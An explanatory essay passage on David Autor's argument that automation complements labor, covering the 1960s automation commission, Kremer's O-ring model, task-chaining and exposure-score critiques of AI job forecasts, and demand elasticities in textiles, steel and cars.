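# Autor's "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" and the argument that automation complements labor

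## The question Autor asked and the outline of his answer

David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2015) to explain why two centuries of automation have not abolished paid work. Automation here means using any machine, from a tractor to a payroll program, to do work people used to do. Autor argues that machines replace people in some tasks and make the remaining tasks more valuable, while the extra output and income create new demand for labor.

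Most workplace machines are designed to save labor, and they do reduce the human work needed for each unit of output. The largest case is farming, which by Autor's figures employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Since engineers keep inventing more such machines, Autor asked whether we should be surprised that most people still have work. The share of the population in paid employment rose over the twentieth century, and unemployment fluctuated with the business cycle but did not increase in the long run.

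Part of the rise in employment came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid work. Hours per worker also fell, partly because more people chose to work part-time. According to estimates a presidential commission published in 1966, the average dropped from 2,662 hours a year in 1909 to 1,999 in 1964. Neither change resolves the puzzle, because nearly two-fifths of the labor force still had to find work outside farming.

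### Earlier alarms

The Luddites, English textile artisans of the early nineteenth century, smashed machines that they expected to destroy their livelihoods. Economists have usually accused them of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, so any gain in productivity must put somebody out of a job. But the fear kept coming back, as Autor (2014) recounted in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment." He thought it was temporary and expected a fifteen-hour working week within a century.

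The American automation scare of the early 1960s began in a recession. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, according to *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. In February 1961, TIME published *The Automation Jobless*, which reported that chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3 percent since 1956 while output rose 27 percent. At the Census Bureau, 50 people had just done tabulations that took 4,100 statisticians in 1950. A Pennsylvania congressman told the magazine of a deeper worry, "the worker who is not hired". The story also acknowledged that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from the jobs lost to the recession.

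The job of separating them went to the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, created by a law that President Lyndon Johnson signed in August 1964. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in 1966.

The commission's reasoning was mostly arithmetic. If productivity and the labor force both grow, unemployment falls only when

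growth of total output > growth of the labor force + growth of output per hour − decline in hours worked.

Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by 2.4 percent a year, too slowly to keep unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 while productivity kept rising. The commission wrote that "the basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." It therefore attributed the general level of unemployment to weak demand, and said that technology affected which workers and places had it.

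Autor quotes that line, and it is a fair summary of his own view, but he omits the next sentence, which says that economic policy has a continuous obligation to match growth in productive potential with growth in purchasing power. The commission expected work to persist on the condition that policy kept demand growing, and it looked only ten years ahead because the law required no more. It also took displacement seriously. Productivity gains in farming had helped to cut the number of farmers and farmworkers from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left moved from rural poverty to urban ghettos. The commission recommended an income floor for every family and public jobs for the hard-core unemployed. Five members, including Reuther, still complained that the report lacked urgency.

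A more radical group had already given up on employment as the main source of income. In *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 open letter to President Johnson, the Ad Hoc Committee wrote that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken." The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The letter came before the commission, since a reply sent to the committee on the President's behalf mentions that he had asked Congress to set the commission up. Autor's 2014 paper mistakenly dates the letter to 1966 and presents it as a sign that the commission had failed to calm its critics.

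### From Jackson Hole to the journal

The 2015 essay grew out of that 2014 paper, which Autor wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The symposium draws most of the world's central bankers. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Foreword* (2014), the organizers chose labor markets as the theme partly because many economies had not yet recovered from the 2007–09 financial crisis and partly because technology and trade were removing middle-skill jobs. The paradox in the paper's title is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know how to do many things they cannot put into explicit rules.

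By then, people were worried about automation again. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, also at MIT, warned that digital technology would leave many people behind and that there had never been a worse time to have only ordinary skills. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had gone further in a widely cited 2013 paper, claiming that with enough data it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, except where engineering bottlenecks remained.

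Autor complained that journalists and even experts overstate how far machines replace people and overlook how far machines make people more productive. His explanation for this bias is plausible. Newspapers report a new example every day of a machine doing a person's work, while the offsetting gains are spread across the economy and hard to identify as they happen. He agreed with Brynjolfsson and McAfee that technology was affecting workers very unequally, but disagreed with Frey and Osborne on the more basic question of what machines could do.

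### The terms of the argument

A *task* is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as kneading dough. A *job* is a bundle of tasks. A baker kneads dough, shapes loaves, watches the oven, orders flour and talks to customers. A machine is a *substitute* for labor when it performs a task that a person would otherwise have done, as an electric mixer does when it kneads. It is a *complement* when more or better machines raise the value of people's work. The mixer can also be a complement, because with more dough to shape, an hour of skilled shaping can earn more than it did.

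An *elasticity* measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, in percentages. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a bakery cuts its prices by 10 percent and sells 20 percent more bread, the elasticity is about 2 and its revenue rises. If it sells only 3 percent more, the elasticity is about 0.3 and customers spend less on bread. Income elasticity measures how the quantity bought responds to buyers' income instead of the price. A family that grows richer may buy hardly any more bread but eat out much more often.

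Two other elasticities matter later. The elasticity of labor supply measures how many more people offer to do a kind of work when its pay rises. Higher pay draws many more people to shop work but few to surgery, at least for some years. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, task or good can replace another. It is high for butter and margarine and low for flour and yeast. When it is below one, economists call the two things gross complements.

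The *labor share* is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. If the bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and power, and $600 of that goes to wages, its labor share is 60 percent.

### Six steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Machines take over some tasks.** A firm buys a machine because it does a task more cheaply or reliably than a person, and each unit of output then needs less labor. Autor accepts this without reservation.
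2. **The remaining tasks gain value.** Most production needs several inputs that cannot stand in for one another, so improving one makes the others more worth having. Autor's model is O-ring production, in which the qualities of all tasks multiply, so that one bad task spoils the output.
3. **Output and income rise.** The same workforce can make more, goods become cheaper, and somebody has more to spend, whether as a worker, an owner or a customer.
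4. **Demand for labor follows.** If buyers respond strongly to lower prices, the automating industry may itself hire more people. If they do not, the industry shrinks, as farming did, and the money they save goes to other things that people make or do.
5. **Labor supply settles who gains.** Where few people can do the tasks that have become more valuable, pay rises. Where many can, newcomers hold it down. This step does much to explain how the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs at the expense of the middle, which economists call polarization, can raise pay at the top without doing the same at the bottom.
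6. **Some tasks stay out of machines' reach.** Autor had in mind work that calls for flexibility, judgment and common sense, which people do without being able to state the rules.

The last of these is a premise of the second, because a worker gains from a better machine only if the worker still does something the machine does not. Step 3 does not depend on this premise, since output would rise even if machines did everything. Step 4 depends on a version of it, because new spending creates jobs only when it goes to goods and services that still require human work. Step 4 also depends on demand keeping up, as the commission argued in 1966.

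How far the sixth step holds depends on whether engineers will soon build machines that can do the vast majority of tasks. Autor's reading of the evidence suggested that they would not. He did not claim that theory settles the question, and wrote that there is "no fundamental economic law" that guarantees every adult a living "solely on the basis of sound mind and good character". He was also careful about the present, adding that technological change "is not necessarily employment-increasing or Pareto-improving" (a Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off).

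Conversable Economist reports that people who hear about the 1960s scare tend to dismiss it at once because they think today's technology is totally different. It replies that each generation has thought its own moment unique and has often looked wrong a few years later. This history is a reason to be suspicious of confident predictions of mass joblessness, but it cannot show that the next technology will behave like the last, as Autor granted. In the historical record, the six steps have held together so far. Whether they continue to do so depends on each step separately, so it is worth examining them individually.

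### Jobs, wages and the labor share

"Automation is good for workers" can mean that there are more jobs, that jobs pay better, or that workers receive a larger share of what the economy earns (the labor share). These can move in different directions. Suppose the bakery pays two bakers $300 a day each out of the $1,000 it has left after other costs. It buys new machinery, the $1,000 becomes $2,000, and it employs three bakers at $320 each. There are more jobs and better wages, but the labor share has dropped from 60 to 48 percent. Or suppose the $1,000 becomes $1,250 and the three bakers earn $250 each. Employment is up by half and the labor share is still 60 percent, but each baker earns less than before.

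Most of the history above concerns only the number of jobs. In February 2014, the Chicago Initiative on Global Markets polled a panel of senior academic economists at leading American universities about both jobs and wages. Autor, a member of the panel, reported the results at Jackson Hole. Of those polled, 88 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. On wages, 43 percent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median pay had stagnated over the previous decade, and 28 percent disagreed. Autor called the results stunning because they suggested that a plurality of mainstream economists had at least tentatively accepted that a decade of technical progress had left the median worker no better off.

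Step 4 is mainly about the number of jobs, and steps 2 and 5 are mainly about wages. None of the six steps determines the third outcome, the labor share, which depends on who receives the extra income in step 3. Autor's essay charts employment and pay across occupations in some detail but not the labor share, so a fall in that share would be compatible with nearly everything he showed.

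## Why automating some tasks raises the value of the rest

Autor's central claim is that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it." This assumes that each task is essential, so a better spreadsheet does not remove the need for someone who knows which question to ask. Autor borrowed a model to make that assumption precise.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The cheap seal had hardened in the cold the night before launch, and its failure destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. One faulty part was enough to make the flight fail, however good the other parts were.

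In the model, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the chance that the task goes right. The value of improving one task depends on how well all the others are done.

Suppose a product takes ten tasks and each goes right nine times in ten. Output is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Raising the tenth task from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts output to 0.368, a gain of about 0.019. If machines take over the other nine tasks and do them at 0.99, output starts at 0.822, and the same improvement lifts it to 0.868, a gain of about 0.046. The improvement is now worth about 2.4 times as much, although neither the tenth worker nor the task has changed.

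This depends on output being the product of the ten qualities. If output were their average, the tenth worker's improvement would add 0.005 in both cases, however well the other nine performed.

The effect reverses when the machines are worse than the people they replace. If the firm replaces nine workers at 0.9 with cheap software at 0.8, the tenth worker's improvement adds only 0.007. So Kremer's formula supports Autor's claim for machines that make a step more reliable. Autor extends the claim by analogy to machines that make a step cheaper or faster, but the formula is not enough on its own to support this because it doesn't include price or speed.

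### What happens to the freed time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, fill that gap by giving the worker a fixed amount of time. A post on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the basic version of their model. A worker has h hours to spread over the n tasks of a job. Spending some hours on a task produces quality equal to those hours times a, where a is the worker's productivity. The tasks are all alike, so the best plan is to split the time equally, and output is

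(a × h/n)ⁿ

The firm can also rent a machine for any task. The machine costs r and delivers a fixed quality θ, and the worker then spends no time on that task. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k that are left, and output becomes

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can give more attention to a difficult negotiation. Autor's bank tellers, who turned from counting cash to selling loans once cash machines spread, roughly fit this pattern too.

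For a numerical case, take ten hours, ten tasks and a equal to 1. Each task starts with one hour and a quality of 1, and output is 1. (Quality here is an index with no ceiling, no longer a probability.)

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Machine quality at which output stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 12.1 | 0.44 |
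| 5 | 2 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.77 |

The last column shows that the machine can be much worse than the worker was and still raise output. When the firm automates one task, output rises as long as the machine reaches 39 percent of the worker's old quality, because the worker does the other nine tasks better. Output peaks at six automated tasks and then falls, because by then the worker has improved so much at each remaining task that a machine of quality 1 would do it far worse.

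The size of these gains shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. That might be roughly true of preparing a negotiation, but a second hour spent approving the same time sheets adds nothing. Where extra time improves quality only a little, automation can still raise the value of the remaining tasks, but the gains are much smaller, and they appear only if the machine is nearly as good as the person at the task it takes over.

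Automation in this model tends to come in jumps, even if the machines improve smoothly. Suppose each machine rents for 3 units of output and the firm keeps its one worker at the same wage however many tasks it automates. At a machine quality of 0.86, the firm automates nothing, because no number of machines would cover their rent. At 0.88, its best choice is to automate five tasks at once. A single machine would still lose money, because the firm recovers the rent only when several machines together free enough of the worker's time to improve the remaining tasks. A firm that has automated nothing may therefore be close to automating half the job.

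Gans and Goldfarb also find that labor income can rise under partial automation because the worker's time now multiplies a larger total. How much of the gain reaches the worker depends partly on how many other people could do the remaining tasks, which is the fifth step of Autor's argument. A post titled *O-Ring Automation* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted their abstract and commented that the share of labor "is unlikely to collapse", but the labor share can fall even when pay rises. If the worker in the table earned 0.6 out of an output of 1 and now earns 6 out of 32, pay has risen tenfold and the labor share has dropped from 60 to 19 percent.

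### What exposure scores leave out

Gans and Goldfarb direct their results at a popular way of estimating how AI will affect jobs. An analyst lists the tasks in an occupation, usually from the American database O\*NET, rates whether AI could do each one or speed it up, and reports the share it could as the occupation's "exposure". In the best-known example, from 2023, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. They estimated that around 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that roughly 19 percent could have at least half affected.

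They were clear that this measured where AI could be involved, not how many jobs would disappear. Many readers still take "80 percent exposed" to mean that four-fifths of a job will vanish. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a weekend project that ranked occupations by how digital they are, it went viral as a forecast of layoffs despite his caveat.

The exposure score can be read as a forecast of job losses only if tasks are separable, so that automating three tasks out of ten removes 30 percent of the need for labor and leaves the other seven unchanged. In the table above, automating three of ten tasks multiplies one worker's output by twelve. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks are complements. But a twelvefold rise in output per worker preserves jobs only if buyers want the extra output or quality.

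For some jobs, the scores may err in the opposite direction. Imas's newsletter post gives an example in which automating a task costs $10 million. A firm that automates the last human task in a job saves the whole wage, but if nineteen other tasks remain, it still needs the worker and gains much less. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. By this reasoning, the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks may be at more risk than management consultants, who score higher on exposure but combine seven or eight different tasks. This is a prediction about incentives, and the driverless trucks now in commercial use still run on constrained routes.

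Another difficulty is that a job's tasks can change. In the model in Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), a job's wage reflects its most expert task, and firms include less expert tasks in the same job only because anyone else who took them over would have to reconstruct what came before. A machine with standardized interfaces can lead a firm to split a job in two. Firms may also merge jobs when AI preserves context between workers, even if it automates nothing. Automating a task can also eliminate the junior role that used to perform it while leaving the senior job intact, and a score computed for the senior job would not reflect that loss.

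Autor has come to a similar view of the term. "Is it the case that if you're exposed, you're hosed?" he asked in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*. He compared taxi drivers, whose numbers rose 249 percent between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, with proofreaders, whose wages rose while their numbers fell. Automation affected both occupations, but no one could have predicted from an average exposure score which outcome to expect.

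Radiology, the usual example of AI complementing a profession, is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015, and reading images takes up a minority of their time. Both facts fit the O-ring story. But the article also reports that the models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, and that regulators and insurers are reluctant to approve or cover fully autonomous ones. Where machines do not yet perform the task, or are not allowed to, radiology provides little evidence of what happens to the rest of a job once a machine does.

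### Chains of steps without a human check

In the analysis so far, the firm compares a person and a machine one task at a time, even when automating one task changes the return on the next. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) start from the order in which steps follow one another and reach a result less favorable to workers.

A data scientist might define a business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. A person can do each step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, which Demirer and colleagues call augmentation. The firm can also give AI several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have a person check only the last output. Only the steps inside the chain, before the final check, count as automated. If AI finds the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report, the data scientist checks only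 the report.

AI sometimes fails, and the worker has to prompt and check again until it succeeds. The expected human time for a chain is therefore

time for one check of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where the q's are the chances that AI succeeds at each of the chain's m steps. This is Kremer's product again, now inside the machine's part of the work. A longer chain fails more often, but it needs only one check per attempt.

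In their numerical example, the first step takes a person 25 units of time. AI succeeds at it 95 percent of the time, but checking its work would also take 25. The second step takes a person 6 units, and AI succeeds at it only 30 percent of the time. The third takes a person 8 units, or 4 to check, and AI succeeds at it 90 percent of the time. If the firm judged each step separately, it would give the first two to the person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving AI all three and checking once takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. AI gets the second step even though the person is much better at it, because having a person do that step would also require 25 units to do or check the first.

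Chains of tasks done by AI complicate Autor's claim. In the O-ring account, workers become more valuable because they are good at the tasks that remain. But a firm may give AI a task that people still do better, because it sits between tasks that AI does well. In the longer run, when the firm can redraw jobs and adjust wages, the chain also requires only the skill to check its final output, so the firm may hire someone with less expertise than the person who used to do the steps.

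The argument depends heavily on the assumption that checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone, though Demirer and colleagues note that a small overhead for each added step would not change the logic. A more serious problem is that the model assumes the worker can always recognize a failed run from its final output. Someone reading a polished report may well miss a mistake in how the AI selected the data, which is a reason to keep a person in the middle of the chain.

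The order of steps also affects how much AI a firm uses. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm does everything by hand, at a cost of 28. If the two good steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and the cost falls to about 24.2. AI use also jumps in this model, as it does in Gans and Goldfarb's, but here the reason is that a longer chain becomes worthwhile once AI reaches a certain quality.

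The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Demirer and colleagues combined the O\*NET task lists with records of which tasks people brought to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Runs of AI-performed tasks averaged 1.45 steps, which is short but longer than chance would produce. With controls for the type of occupation or work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was.

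The evidence for the prediction about dispersion was weaker. Among O\*NET occupations, whether the exposed tasks were scattered made no statistically detectable difference to how much people used AI. It did make a detectable difference in a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, where practitioners had recorded the steps in order. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where the order is measured well. This is plausible, but they also had to match the AI labels to that catalogue roughly. They present all the results as associations, not causal effects. Because the usage data come from conversations with a chatbot, we can probably learn little from them about newer systems that carry out long sequences of steps on their own.

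### Telephone operators at AT&T

AT&T's history shows how long interdependence between tasks can delay automation. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) studies how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for a century, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. In the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

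AT&T knew as early as the 1900s that manual switching was reaching its limits. A large city had billions of possible connections, so service got worse and the company needed ever more operators. But it had built its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer relations around those operators, so a mechanical switch was of little use until AT&T adapted the technology and the business to each other. Feigenbaum and Gross describe telephone switching as an "integral task", meaning one that complements many others. They contrast it with laundry, where an automatic washer could replace a person with few other changes.

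Interdependence mostly explains why AT&T started late, but the six decades that adoption took after 1919 had more to do with costs. Mechanical switching was worth the money where a large network had made manual connection unmanageably complex. Its benefits shrank quickly in small markets, so much of rural America had to wait for better technology or more customers. The Depression and the Second World War slowed adoption further. As a regulated monopoly, AT&T was an unusual firm, though Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave it reasons to invest in such equipment.

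Census records and the dates on which cities adopted mechanical switching between 1910 and 1940 show a large fall in the number of operators and growth in the numbers of electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors. The number of workers under each manager fell. Automation raised the value of other tasks at AT&T, as Autor's argument predicts, but those tasks mostly belonged to other occupations. The operators' own task complemented nearly everything the company did, which protected their jobs for about thirty years after the switch was invented, until AT&T automated the task.

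### The last human task

If the firm automates every task in Gans and Goldfarb's model, so that k equals n, output is θⁿ and no longer depends on the worker's hours. Further improvements in the machines then don't make anyone's work more valuable. Automation therefore raises the value of work only if people still do at least one task better or more cheaply than machines. In the chaining model, that advantage must also be large enough to justify stopping the machines and bringing a person in.

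The same multiplication that makes the last worker's skill more valuable can also strengthen the case for replacing them. In Kremer's example of ten tasks, say a person does the tenth at 0.9 and a new machine could do it at 0.99. Replacing the person adds about 0.035 to output if the other nine tasks are at 0.9, and about 0.082 if they are at 0.99. Better machines elsewhere raise the value of a person's skill as long as the person is better than the machine that could replace them. Once that machine is better, improvements elsewhere increase the output lost by keeping the person by the same factor.

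A reader of the post on Imas's newsletter summed up the implication for office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The reader reasoned that nobody pays to automate one task among twenty, but once others have worked out how to automate nineteen, a firm can save the whole wage by automating the last one. Gans, more cautiously, writes that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

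Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model describes one worker's output, so it does not determine how many people are needed for the tasks that humans still do. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everybody will do the remaining 10 percent. Gans uses lawyers to show that this is only one possibility. Suppose ten lawyers each spend a tenth of their time on strategy and AI takes over everything else. If clients want no more strategy than before, and no better, one lawyer can do all of it. All ten will keep working full-time only if they spend ten times as many hours on strategy and clients will pay for the extra quantity or care, which the model does not guarantee.

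In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), average income per remaining job can hold steady or grow while total labor income collapses, because the number of jobs held by people shrinks at the same rate as total labor income when automation nears completion. If 10,000 jobs at $60,000 become 100 jobs at $90,000, average pay rises by half, but total pay falls from $600 million to $9 million.

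## How cheaper output and higher incomes create demand for labor

Gans's ten lawyers can all keep their jobs if clients buy far more legal strategy once it gets cheaper. If clients buy little more, they spend less on lawyers and have money left for other things, and the businesses that sell those things may have to hire. Autor relies on both higher sales in the industry that automates and new spending elsewhere.

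### Jobs in the industry that automates

Let a be the labor an industry needs per unit of output, relative to what it needed before automating, so that a = 0.5 means half as much. Suppose wages stay the same and the price falls in line with labor cost, so the new price is also a times the old one. If the price elasticity of demand is e at every price, buyers take a⁻ᵉ times as many units as before. Employment is labor per unit times units sold, so relative to its old level it is

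a × a⁻ᵉ = a¹⁻ᵉ

For an industry that halves its labor per unit, this gives:

| Price elasticity (e) | Units sold, relative to before | Employment, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 (down 29 percent) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 (up 41 percent) |

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derives the same rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). For each 1 percent rise in output per worker, employment in the industry changes by e − 1 percent, where e is the elasticity of demand. In *Automation and jobs*, a column for a general audience, he concludes that productivity growth influences how fast employment changes, while the elasticity determines whether it rises or falls. When demand is elastic, faster automation therefore makes employment grow faster.

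The rule assumes that competition forces firms to pass their savings on to buyers. A firm with few rivals can keep some of the savings as profit, which gives buyers less reason to buy more. The rule also treats labor as the only cost. If wages are half the cost of a product and the other costs don't change, halving the labor per unit cuts the price by only a quarter, and employment holds steady only if the elasticity of demand is about 2.4. On the other hand, automation can improve quality or speed up delivery, which attracts buyers even without a price cut.

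### Textiles, steel and cars

American industry has produced both outcomes, sometimes in the same trade a century apart. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Machines took over 98 percent of the labor in weaving a yard of cloth, and the number of weaving jobs still increased, as Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, points out. Then the jobs went. Makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelmakers went from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same years. Productivity in both industries grew at similar rates during the rise and during the fall, so Bessen looks for the difference in demand. His estimates of the price elasticity, which he calls very rough, fall steeply:

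| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people run out of valuable uses for a product. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and they bought little extra cloth when prices fell further.

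Bessen models this with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that buyers value different uses of the same good differently. Suppose a household has many possible uses for cloth, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard, and buys cloth for every use worth more than the price. Since the price is proportional to labor per yard, employment is proportional to price times quantity.

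| Price per yard | Share of possible uses bought | Price elasticity | Employment (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10% | 9 | 36 |
| $7 | 30% | 2.3 | 84 |
| $5 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| $3 | 70% | 0.4 | 84 |
| $1 | 90% | 0.1 | 36 |

Employment rises and then falls even though the household's tastes never change and the price only goes down. Bessen proves that the elasticity also drops from above one to below one if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution, so the pattern doesn't depend on the values being evenly spread.

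With a lognormal distribution and output per hour as its only explanatory variable, the model accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person in each of the three industries. This close fit is limited evidence for the model, because consumption and productivity both followed long, smooth trends that many curves that rise and flatten would track. The effects of lower prices and higher incomes are also hard to separate, since both changes happened at once. Bessen emphasizes prices because they changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, real output per person in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the price of cloth fell correspondingly. The model overpredicts employment in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports took some of the jobs.

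If demand has leveled off for manufactured goods but not for many services, computers should have reduced employment in manufacturing and not elsewhere. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) found roughly this pattern for 1984 to 2007. Greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in jobs in other industries. Bessen presents this as support for Autor's essay, but the support is indirect because he didn't measure whether demand for services is more elastic. He inferred it from the history of three manufacturing industries.

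His 2016 study of occupations found that average computer use was associated with employment growth about 1.7 percent a year faster than with no computer use. But occupations also grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, so that figure partly counts jobs that moved from one occupation to another. Desktop publishing, for example, let graphic designers do work that typesetters used to do. After allowing for such shifts, computer use was associated with a gain of about 0.45 percent a year.

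### Spending the savings elsewhere

Where the elasticity is low, as in farming, the automating industry sheds jobs. Autor replies that "the surplus income can be spent elsewhere", and the formula above gives the size of that surplus. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price leads people to buy 1.41 times as much, so they spend 29 percent less than before. Employment also fell by 29 percent, because price and labor per unit fall together. The money buyers save is therefore exactly what used to pay the displaced workers.

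If buyers spend the money they save on other things whose price consists entirely of wages, the sellers can hire as many people as the first industry let go. The same accounting applies when buyers spend more on the automated product. With an elasticity of 1.5, they spend 41 percent more on it, and unless their incomes have grown, the extra money comes out of their other spending. In both cases, automation in this simple economy leaves total employment unchanged, and people get more goods for the same work. The outcome can be worse in an actual economy. Buyers may hold on to the money, which is why the 1966 commission insisted that policy keep purchasing power growing. The new jobs may also require skills that the displaced workers don't have, or be in places where they don't live.

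Some of Autor's examples of where the money went are connected with the new technology. In the 1920s, cars destroyed the trades that served horse travel, and roadside motels and fast food grew up to serve motorists. His more important examples have nothing to do with new technology. Machines of the time neither replaced nor greatly improved restaurant meals, cleaning, haircare or personal fitness, but he thinks demand for them rises faster than income.

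The economist William Baumol analyzed such "technologically lagging" activities in 1967. Imagine 100 workers, half of them making manufactured goods and half cutting hair. Over a century, output per worker in manufacturing rises sixteenfold, which takes growth of about 2.8 percent a year, while a haircut takes as long as ever. Goods become very cheap compared with haircuts, and where people end up working depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two:

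| Elasticity of substitution | Workers making goods | Workers cutting hair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 20 |

When haircuts and goods are poor substitutes, people want more of both as goods get cheaper, and most of the workforce has to move to the slow sector to supply the haircuts. In the top row, people get 60 percent more haircuts than before and more than six times as many goods. When the two are good substitutes, cheaper goods draw spending and workers away from haircuts.

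This is why Autor attaches a condition to his argument, citing his 2013 work with the economist David Dorn. Jobs can grow in lagging activities as productivity rises elsewhere only if the elasticity of substitution between leading and lagging sectors is at most one. At exactly one, no workers move in this example, but the example assumes that people split their spending the same way at any income. If they spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer, as Autor believes, workers move toward services even when the elasticity is one.

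The condition seems to have held in rich countries in recent decades. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018), Autor and the economist Anna Salomons studied 28 industries in 19 countries from 1970 to 2007. On average, an industry whose productivity grew 1 percent faster than the rest lost about 0.6 percent of its share of total value added. If the industries' outputs had been close substitutes, those with faster productivity growth would have gained share.

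Bessen objects that Baumol's account cannot explain the nineteenth century, when productivity grew by about 3 percent a year in American cotton mills and by 2.3 to 2.6 percent in growing corn, oats and wheat, yet workers moved from farms to mills. This objection defeats the account only if the elasticity stays fixed. Much early cloth was made slowly at home, and factory cloth was an excellent substitute for it. A sector can gain workers while its products are replacing something else, then lose them once the replacement is complete.

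### Do wants keep growing?

Cheaper output and higher incomes stop creating demand for labor if people eventually have enough of everything. Autor's main evidence that this doesn't happen is a calculation in a footnote. The average American worker earned $633 in 1915, which is $14,711 in 2015 prices. Average weekly pay in April 2015 was $858, so a worker could earn a full 1915 income in about 17 weeks and take the rest of the year off. Since most people don't do this, Autor concludes that their wants have grown along with productivity.

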